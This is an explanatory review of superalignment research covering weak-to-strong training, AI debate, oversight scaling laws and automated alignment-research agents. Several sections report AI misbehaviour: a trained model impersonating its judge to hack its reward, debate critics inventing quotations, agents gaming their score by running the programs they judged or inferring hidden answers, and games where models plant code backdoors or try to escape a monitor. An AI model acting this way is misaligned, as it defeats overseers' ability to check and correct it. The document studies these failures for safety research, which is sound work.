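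Charikar and colleagues relaxed the last two assumptions in a second theorem, which adds error terms that shrink as the student comes closer to being able to represent the truth and as the number of labels grows. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification, including training with cross-entropy. Instead of assuming convexity, they used blends of several strong models, which leaves an error term that vanishes as the number of models in the blend grows.

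The result is attractive for superalignment because a developer could measure the misfit between the student and its labels without knowing the right answers, and use it to calculate the minimum improvement. But the guarantee holds only if the student can represent the truth, or come close, and the developer could not check that on a task where nobody knows the truth.

The misfit in the theorem includes only the disagreement that remains after the student has matched the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. If the student can reproduce the labels perfectly, the misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement. This would apply to a superhuman model that could predict human raters' answers precisely.

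Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) studied a case much like this in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. Their student can represent the supervisor's bias exactly, and they proved that plain finetuning cannot remove it. In one practical example, they taught GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate by finetuning it on answers from a weaker model, Falcon 7B. These answers were in the right style but often wrong. One gave John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the finetuned GPT-3.5 promised in pirate talk to find some but didn't give any.

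To fix this, the researchers showed the original GPT-3.5 a few of the weak answers as examples and asked it to answer the training questions itself. Its answers used the pirate style and correctly named Paul Newman. The researchers then used these answers as training labels. This works when the supervisor gets the intention right but the details wrong, and the stronger model can supply the correct details. It would help less if the supervisor's intention were wrong.

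### What the 2026 papers add

In May 2026, Yao, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how much the student's performance depends on its pretraining. They took 154 versions of Pythia and 317 of OLMo, both seven-billion-parameter models, saved at successive points in pretraining. They trained each version to predict which replies people found more helpful or more harmless, using labels from a one-billion-parameter model of the same family.

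The earliest versions, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not outperform their supervisors. Later ones did, by a margin that grew and then levelled off. The paper calls this a phase transition, although it also describes the improvement as progressive. The best predictor of success was how accurately a linear probe could read the right answer from the model before it was trained on the weak model's answers. On the harmlessness task, the probe's accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation among the Pythia versions. This is good evidence, at least on these two tasks, that strong models outperform their supervisors by drawing on prior knowledge.

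Yao and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model of learning, a student starting from random settings would fail even with perfect labels. Pretraining puts the student close enough to the truth for weak labels to bring it closer, until the supervisor's bias stops further progress. The proof represents pretraining with principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, which they acknowledge may not capture everything that happens in a large language model.

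Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how the student finds the right knowledge. In their theoretical model, pretraining has already narrowed the relevant feature down to a small region but has not identified it. They proved that training on a weak supervisor's outputs can locate the feature with relatively few examples, while leaving the student's other abilities largely intact. Ordinary finetuning on the true reward for the same task could destroy abilities similar to the new one.

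The benefit in that last comparison does not come from the weak labels alone, because the weakly supervised student also practised on inputs drawn from its own prior knowledge, while the other student practised on general ones. The proof covers small two-layer networks, and the researchers tested it only on synthetic data.

A student can beat its supervisor even without greater knowledge or capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a supervisor and a student of the same kind, trained in the same way. The student beat the supervisor only when it saw an intermediate number of labels, where it could learn more of the useful pattern than of the noise. With too few labels it learned too little about the task, and with too many it learned to reproduce the supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite earlier work on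 language models in which adding labels from a weaker model eventually eliminated the improvement, even when the student was much more capable.

Their proof covers simple linear models, and they found some conditions in which extra labels keep helping a student with more capacity than its supervisor. Still, the proof makes the original experiments harder to interpret. A student that beats its supervisor may be drawing on its own knowledge, or it may just have failed to learn some of the supervisor's random mistakes. The difference matters for human oversight because people's mistakes are often not random.

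### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Burns and colleagues listed two ways in which their set-up might make the problem look easier than it is. They called the first imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they learn from so much human writing. The students in the experiments had not learned to predict small language models in this way, so they may have ignored their supervisors' mistakes partly because those mistakes were hard to learn.

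The researchers tested this by making imitation trivial. They added the supervisor's answer to every question and asked what the student thought. With plain finetuning, average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which had given the paper's best result, it dropped from about 0.8 to 0.046.

This test is extreme, since no rater writes her verdict into the question. But the researchers also made several sets of labels with the same number of mistakes in different places. Random mistakes did little harm, while students quickly learned mistakes that followed a simple rule, such as getting the longest questions wrong. Human mistakes often follow rules too. If a rater approves any program that passes two or three simple tests, a capable model could learn to predict her mistakes.

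The second problem is pretraining leakage. GPT-4 had read text by people who could already do most of these tasks, and had probably seen some of the questions in a slightly different form. A superhuman ability would not appear in anything people had written, so it might be harder to draw out. To test this, the researchers used an old image classifier, AlexNet, to label pictures for newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The larger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of about 0.42. Evidently, weak labels can draw out knowledge even when a model has never seen the answers written down. But people can easily recognise what is in these pictures, so the test doesn't cover superhuman abilities.

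Another difficulty arises if the supervisor and student make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' answers are. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond that level. They also accounted for which wrong answer each model preferred and how confident it was.

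Across 12 pairs of models, students gained more from weak supervision on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. That makes sense, because a supervisor can't fill gaps in the student's knowledge that it shares. A supervisor with different knowledge might even raise the student above the ceiling, since the ceiling model relies only on its own abilities. Goel and colleagues therefore argue that earlier work underestimated how much weak-to-strong training could achieve.

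The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for bootstrapping, where each model supervises the next, because an error common to all of them could pass through the whole chain uncorrected. Using AI judges may not help either. All nine judge models favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

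Human supervisors might do better here, because people and language models often know different things, and that difference helps the student. But people may well also make mistakes that the student can predict, which would make them worse supervisors.

### Good behaviour where the supervisor can see it

PGR is an average, so it can hide where a student fails. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for students that behave well on questions their supervisor understands and badly on questions it doesn't. They trained students to prefer harmless replies, using labels from a weaker model, and then added a conflicting goal. In one version, they directly rewarded the student for preferring the harmful reply. In a more realistic version, they also trained it on examples of helpful replies, since being helpful sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

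The conflicting goal made some previously correct choices wrong. The researchers' "deception score" is the share of these new mistakes that were on questions the student understood and the supervisor did not. They counted a model as understanding a question if, after training on correct answers, it gave the right answer a probability above 0.75. If the conflicting goal made 100 correct choices wrong, and 40 of those were on questions that only the student understood, the score would be 40%.

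The strong student model was expected to give up the choices where it knew the right answer last. In almost every experiment it gave up some of them, and the score for this behavior rose as the gap between the weak supervisor and the student widened. Putting a model of intermediate size between the two only partly reduced the problem.

"Deception" is a strong word for this. The score measures where mistakes occur, not whether the student was trying to hide them, and the researchers had introduced the conflicting goal themselves. The student's greater capability could also explain part of the increase. A more capable student understands more questions that its supervisor doesn't, so even random mistakes would fall among those questions more often. The mistakes are still a practical concern, whatever their cause, because a supervisor who checks only what she understands will miss them, and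 she will miss more as the gap between her and the student grows.

### What a high PGR would establish

A high PGR is evidence that the student already had the ability the task required, and that labels with that number and kind of mistakes were enough to bring it out. It counts against the pessimistic view that a model trained by a weaker supervisor can do no better than the supervisor. PGR also gives researchers a quick way to compare methods.

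A high score for performance gap recovered (PGR) is weaker evidence about human overseers. To calculate PGR, researchers need correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to grade the student model. Nobody has correct answers for the tasks that make superalignment hard, so developers would have to measure PGR where people can check the answers and then assume that the method works equally well where they can't. They would still need that assumption even with a score close to 1, such as the 0.97 that Anthropic reported in 2026 after setting AI agents to work on alignment research.

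The student's remaining mistakes may also matter more than one would expect from their number. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, a student with a PGR of 0.97 is wrong about 11% of the time. If developers used that student as a reward model, the system they trained with it could learn to exploit its mistakes. Burns and colleagues measured the accuracy of their reward models, but left open whether the models would stay accurate when used to train another system.

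They also assumed that a pretrained model would be intelligent without long-term goals of its own, and so would not be trying to mislead anyone before alignment training began. PGR cannot test that, because a model that answered honestly only when it expected someone to check could score perfectly on tasks with known answers. The plan also assumed that the first useful alignment researcher would be only moderately superhuman, perhaps with a gap of no more than about 10,000 times in effective computing power. The researchers did not claim these assumptions were true, and said others should test them or find ways to do without them.

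One of their suggestions is to make the comparison with people more direct by having children of about eight or nine label the data for today's strongest models and adults who know the answers mark the results. The supervisors would then make human mistakes, which a model trained on human writing might easily predict.

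## Using AI to help people judge AI

Scalable oversight uses AI to help the supervisor judge a model's answers, whereas weak-to-strong training relies on the stronger model to avoid repeating its supervisor's mistakes. Scalable oversight assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example of a task that people can judge even if they can't do it. A person may not know how to make a robot do a backflip, but she can see whether it did one. The paper's example of something most people can't judge is a move in the board game Go chosen by the superhuman program AlphaZero. The move's value depends on everything that could follow, so only a player about as strong as AlphaZero could tell whether it was good.

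In Go, people can get around this by having a second copy of AlphaZero answer the move with its best countermove. The first copy replies, and the two play on until the game ends. Even a novice can then see who won, and the result is evidence about whether the original move was good.

Simpler kinds of help include the model-written critiques in OpenAI's 2023 plan. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which such critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics also made up problems. In those experiments, larger models were better critics, but their own output was harder to criticise. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes another approach, "factored cognition", in which a person splits a difficult task into pieces that she can solve in a manageable time. In a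 related proposal, iterated amplification, developers automate a person's basic judgement and build on it to handle harder questions.

People can also read the reasoning many models write out before they answer. This helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not match what drove their actions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitoring its newest model's written reasoning had become less reliable.

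### How a debate works

Irving and his co-authors turned the Go example into a general method for training models. In its basic form, two AI debaters compete to convince a human judge:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each gives an answer, which may be the same as the other's.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and chooses the debater that said the most useful true thing.
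5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each debater learns to win as often as it can.

After training, the model can simply answer questions without a debate. The hope is that it will answer honestly because dishonest answers kept losing.

Suppose someone asks two debaters where to go on holiday. The first says Alaska, and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that her passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second says that an express service takes only two weeks. The person asking may change her mind after each reply, but she doesn't have to think of the passport herself, because each debater gains by raising whatever the other left out. If the first debater switches to Hawaii halfway through, it loses, because it has admitted that Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska.

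That rule keeps debates short. A full answer would have to cover every point for and against every destination, while a debate follows one line of argument. If both debaters choose that line well, the debate's outcome is evidence about all the arguments they left out.

The debate method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues did not claim to have proved this for human judges, and said each setting would need its own test.

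"AI Safety via Debate" proved what debate could achieve with ideal debaters. It replaced the human with H, a fast algorithm that answers yes or no. On its own, H can settle only questions that it can answer quickly, a class called P. If a model supplies an answer x to a question q and H only has to check it, H can settle the larger class NP, which consists of questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning "there is an x that passes the check". If a second debater adds an objection y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning "there is an answer that survives every objection". With enough turns, debate covers PSPACE, the very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

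One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater states how many primes are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the second debater says which. The first debater then splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. But the second debater must know which half is wrong every time. The proof ensures this by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real system has.

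The paper's only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits and an image classifier as the judge. The classifier could see only six pixels of each picture. When debaters competed to convince it, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Human judges

Most later experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. Researchers usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that chatbot users often face much the same situation, because they must decide whether to accept one model's answer.

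In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let debaters read a text that the judge could not see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and better still when the researchers optimised the debaters to be persuasive. But the debaters may have helped mainly by finding relevant passages. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves.

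In another 2024 study, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and problems involving images. Debate still beat consultancy, but by a smaller margin. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer alone.

For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, neither given a hidden text, argued opposite sides in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. Participants chose between a true and a false statement before reading the debate and again afterward. About half began with a mistaken belief about the topic.

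Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy made no significant difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate result is encouraging but modest, because more than half of the gain only brought people up to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Pooling people's verdicts improved accuracy. When the researchers gave more weight to confident answers, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. People who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 75% of the time. A developer could train only on those verdicts, but would have to discard nearly three quarters of the judgements.

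Other experiments cast doubt on how much harder it is to lie. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and people were when they argued for true and false claims. Being right gave the AI systems less of an advantage than it gave the people. When listeners were initially unsure, the AI systems were about equally persuasive whether the claim was true or false. However, nobody argued against them, as an opponent would in a debate.

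In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested how rhetoric affects judges when an opponent is also arguing. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then kept the evidence the same but rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or exploit anchoring, the tendency to rely too much on whatever one hears first. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit.

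The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. It worked for either side, so an honest debater could use these techniques too. No single technique had a statistically significant effect. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so rhetoric picked at random would probably have a smaller effect. But training selects rhetoric in a similar way, since a debater repeats whatever has won before.

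### AI judges and training

Irving and his co-authors proposed saving human time by using a reward model, as in RLHF, to predict the judge's verdicts. Many researchers now use a weaker AI model as the judge instead, which also lets them run thousands of debates.

Debate helped AI judges less consistently than it helped people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger judges already answered most questions correctly, so they had less room to improve than the people did.

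The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their verdicts after a debate. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. When the panels mixed different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A panel of identical judges therefore seems to be a poor safeguard.

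Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions that predict when debate will help. One model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. In three of the five model pairings they tried, debate improved the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points compared with consultancy. It made no difference in the other two.

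In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections rather than check them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could run the same test before relying on a judge. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

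These experiments tested debate on finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate to train models, which was its original purpose. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training measure without doing what it was meant to capture. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is like RLHF, but with an AI judge instead of a human rater.

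Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress. Without debate, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. In its solutions, it included comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time, and by 60%, almost always. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

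In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that argued against each solution. If six of the judge's eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Debate held off the exploitation, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on correct answers. With the no-debate model in the supervisor's place, the performance gap recovered was about (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6), or 45%.

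Two percentage points is a small improvement. It matters more that accuracy stayed near its peak, because a developer without correct answers to check against wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think critics will probably exploit judges unless something restrains them. They had told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to nitpick because only successful attacks earned a reward. With a weaker judge, it invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply compensated for much of the judge's weakness.

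In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth. The critic learned only slowly, even though the same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones. This casts some doubt on debate, which assumes that a debater who knows the truth can usually convince the judge of it.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the models cooperate instead of debating. They reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can check. The paper reports that this works better than debate when the judge is much weaker than the models.

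### How the odds change as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a stronger system. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. Each model gets separate ratings for the two roles, based on how often it wins. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which the Guard's chance of winning depends on the difference between the two ratings:

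p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time. A Guard rated 200 points lower than its opponent wins 24% of games, one rated 400 points lower wins 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1%.

The researchers then related these game ratings to the models' general capability, measured by their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena. They expected game ratings to stay flat among models too weak to play at all, rise in a straight line as capability increased beyond that level, and flatten again once models played so well that further capability made no difference. Models showed roughly this pattern in a simple counting game.

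They applied the method to four games that resemble oversight problems:

| Game | What the Houdini does | What the Guard does | Guard's chance of success at a 400-point gap in general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Hides among five villagers and eliminates them one by one | The villagers discuss who it is and vote to remove a player | 13.5% |
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | A judge without the source text picks the right answer | 51.7% |
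| Backdoor Code | Adds a hidden fault to a program that still passes its normal tests | Inspects the program for hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Plays an AI that tries to escape from a fictional company | Plays a monitor that tries to stop it | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is much higher than the results for the other games but barely better than guessing, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, a Guard playing at random would almost never win.

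In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters did not become much better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mostly because more capable attackers produced more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to detect.

The figures for a 400-point gap are extrapolations, because the strongest and weakest models tested were only 274 points apart. All the models dated from early 2025 or before. The researchers also told the models to behave badly, and real deception might look different. The wargame is especially hard to interpret because a third model made up the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. In 12% of the transcripts, the story included a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website.

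### Chaining overseers

A developer might have each model oversee a slightly stronger one, as in OpenAI's plan for automated alignment researchers, so that no overseer is much weaker than the model it oversees. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

For the simplest case, where game ratings rise point for point with general capability, they derive this formula:

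P(n) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))^(−n)

Here n is the number of links, and G is the gap in general capability between the first Guard and the final Houdini. D is the gap between their ratings in the game. In one of the paper's examples, G = 500 and D = 300, so a Guard has a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general capability.

With one link, the Guard is 300 points behind, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + 10^0.75), or about 15%. With two links, each Guard faces an opponent only 250 points more capable in general. The Guard's 200-point advantage in the game reduces that gap to 50 points, so its chance at each link is 1 / (1 + 10^0.125), or about 43%. The chance that both links succeed is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18%.

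| Links | Houdini's lead in the game at each link | Chance of success at each link | Chance that every link succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 points | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 points | 61% | 14% |

Each added link makes every step easier but creates another chance to fail. Two links are best here, but they raise the chance of success by only about three percentage points. Chaining can help much more when the Guard has a larger built-in advantage. When the Houdini is at least as good at the game as a Guard of equal capability, a single link is best. The success rates for the four games already reflect the best number of links, so chaining cannot improve them.

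The formula also treats the links as independent, which they would not be if the models shared blind spots.

The paper contrasts its rough estimates with the standards for other dangerous technologies. US regulators aim for less than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft, and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years for a nuclear reactor. Developers might also have to repeat the oversight process for each new generation of AI. Even if it succeeded 90% of the time, the chance of it succeeding every time would fall below half after seven repetitions.

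### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Debate also has a theoretical weakness, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to address in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. They begin with a case where debate works well. One model writes a large software change, and a second model says that a certain function returns the wrong value. The models argue over each step of the function until they disagree only about which version of a library the company uses. A person can check that without understanding the rest of the code.

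This works only if the second model can find the fault. A dishonest debater could divide an easy question into many claims that are so hard to check that neither side can identify the false one, though the opponent may detect that the conclusion is wrong. If one claim in a thousand is false and the opponent has to guess, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of picking the right one. This problem, known as obfuscated arguments, arose naturally in earlier experiments.

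One solution is to make the first debater write out a complete argument that a person could check, with every plausible objection answered. For a large program, the debater would have to explain how and why every part works. Debate would then lose its main advantage, which is that the judge has to examine only a small part of the argument.

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution, a "prover" breaks its answer into smaller claims. An "estimator" gives the probability that each claim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then challenge one of these probabilities as too high or too low. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

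The prover, the side making the argument, therefore has to find any mistake. If it has hidden a flaw so well that even it can't find the flaw, it has no reliable way to show that the estimator's probabilities are wrong. The researchers prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that depends on a thousand claims all being true is unlikely to be stable. If the claims are independent and each is 99.9% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 37%. In the software example, the prover would do better to provide many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

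The method rejects correct arguments if nobody can put them in a stable form. That is a reasonable tradeoff for safety, but it could rule out some of the difficult work people would want a superhuman system to do. An earlier version of the proof had an error in the main theorem because of how it defined stability, and the July 2026 revision uses a new definition.

The new method still ends with a human judgement. Carro and colleagues cite a separate 2026 theoretical result showing that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win. More diverse juries might reduce that risk if their members don't all make the same mistakes.

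## AI agents set to work on alignment research

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to have AI systems take over this kind of research. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial of the idea that used weak-to-strong training as the research problem. Leike, formerly of the OpenAI team, was one of the researchers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) is a plainer account for the public.

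Weak-to-strong training suited the trial because each method gets a score, called performance gap recovered (PGR). An agent can try a method, see its PGR and try another without anyone having to read the agent's work.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the strong student four billion. Both were open Qwen models, small enough that each training run took less than two hours. Their task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. To set a baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23.

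Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem. Each had its own workspace and the code for the human baselines. They posted findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code. The researchers removed the correct answers from the workspaces, so to test a method, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

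The agents chose their own experiments, but the researchers gave each one a vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data or examining the model's internals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. A fixed workflow also made them less effective, because it had them run full experiments before quickly checking whether an idea was any good. The researchers also chose the problem, built the datasets and wrote the scoring system, so Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, understated his colleagues' part when he wrote in *Import AI 454* that proposing directions was the only meaningful role a human played.

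The comparison with people favors the agents. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in about 110 hours, against the agents' 800, and these two were tuning existing methods rather than inventing new ones. The agents could also query the scoring server as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test questions more like practice questions. A method picked because it did well on one set of questions will usually do a little worse on the next. Still, these advantages probably don't explain the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, since the best method also did well on a subject the agents had not been working on.

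### How one of the methods works

The technical post describes several of the agents' methods. The best of these scored 0.93 and uses the fact that a good judge should prefer the same reply whichever one comes first.

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders, and train a probe on its internal activity to find a pattern that flips when the order does. This needs no labels. The pattern may well track which reply is better, but the probe can't tell which end of it means "better", so the method takes the end that agrees with the teacher more often.
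2. Compare the probe's verdicts with the teacher's labels. Where they agree, give the example a high weight. Where they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so nearly ignore the example.
3. Train the student on the reweighted examples, with each pair in both orders.
4. Make small random changes to the student, and move it towards the ones that make its answers more confident and more consistent when the replies swap places. This step uses no labels either.
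5. Do all of this 16 times from different random starting points and average the predictions, leaving out the extremes.

The teacher contributes surprisingly little. It determines which end of the pattern is which and casts doubt on some examples, and the rest comes from what the student already knows, much as Burns and colleagues had proposed. The weakness is in the fourth step, because a student can be confident and consistent but wrong. For example, a student that always preferred the longer reply would pass it perfectly.

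### Mathematics, code and a production model

The researchers then applied two of the methods to checking mathematics and code, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the human baseline. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

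They also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which was within the noise. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production. Anthropic also calls the method they tested the agents' most effective, but the technical post identifies it as one that scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, nobody has reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

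Before any training, the 0.78 method takes the strong model's probability that each reply is better, then combines it with an estimate of how often the teacher is wrong on similar examples. Suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B and is right 70% of the time on such examples. The strong model's odds for A are 4 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.3/0.7 to account for the teacher's choice gives about 1.7 to 1, or 63%, so the method still picks A.

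On the production data, the strong model's own preferences were too weak for this to work. If the model gives answer A a 50% chance, a teacher label against A lowers that to 30%, so the label stands whether or not it is right. The researchers suspected they had asked the question badly, because they made the model answer with a single letter without reasoning first. One attempt with one method is weak evidence either way, but the researchers accept that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

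### Gaming the score

Several agents raised their scores without solving the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. Another ran the programs it was supposed to judge to see which ones worked. Others kept only their luckiest runs, or worked out some of the hidden answers from how the score changed. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. For the main experiment, the researchers used chat replies, where they found hacking hardest.

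None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. When they blocked some, the agents found others, and limiting submissions helped only when the agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Some of the shortcuts in mathematics and code worked on test questions from a different source, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed them. The problem had been chosen for its clean score, but the score alone wasn't enough to reveal the shortcuts. The researchers caught them because they could follow what the agents had done and see that it wasn't what they had meant.

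### Ten faults in existing models

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the more practical job of repairing specific faults in small open models of roughly two to seven billion parameters.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap to a perfect score closed by the agents' best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
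| Deception | Says something it has shown it knows to be false, under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request disguised to get past its safeguards | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
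| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

After other agents had surveyed the literature, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent wrote a short paper on each method before seeing any results. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, checked the code against the rules, which banned benchmark data and answers copied from stronger models. The agent then trained the faulty model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it.

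The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Unlike PGR, this measures progress towards a perfect score of 1, so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The researchers used three to five benchmarks for each fault and combined the results with a geometric mean. For example, results of 0.9 and 0.4 on two benchmarks give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If a method makes no progress on one of the benchmarks, its total is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

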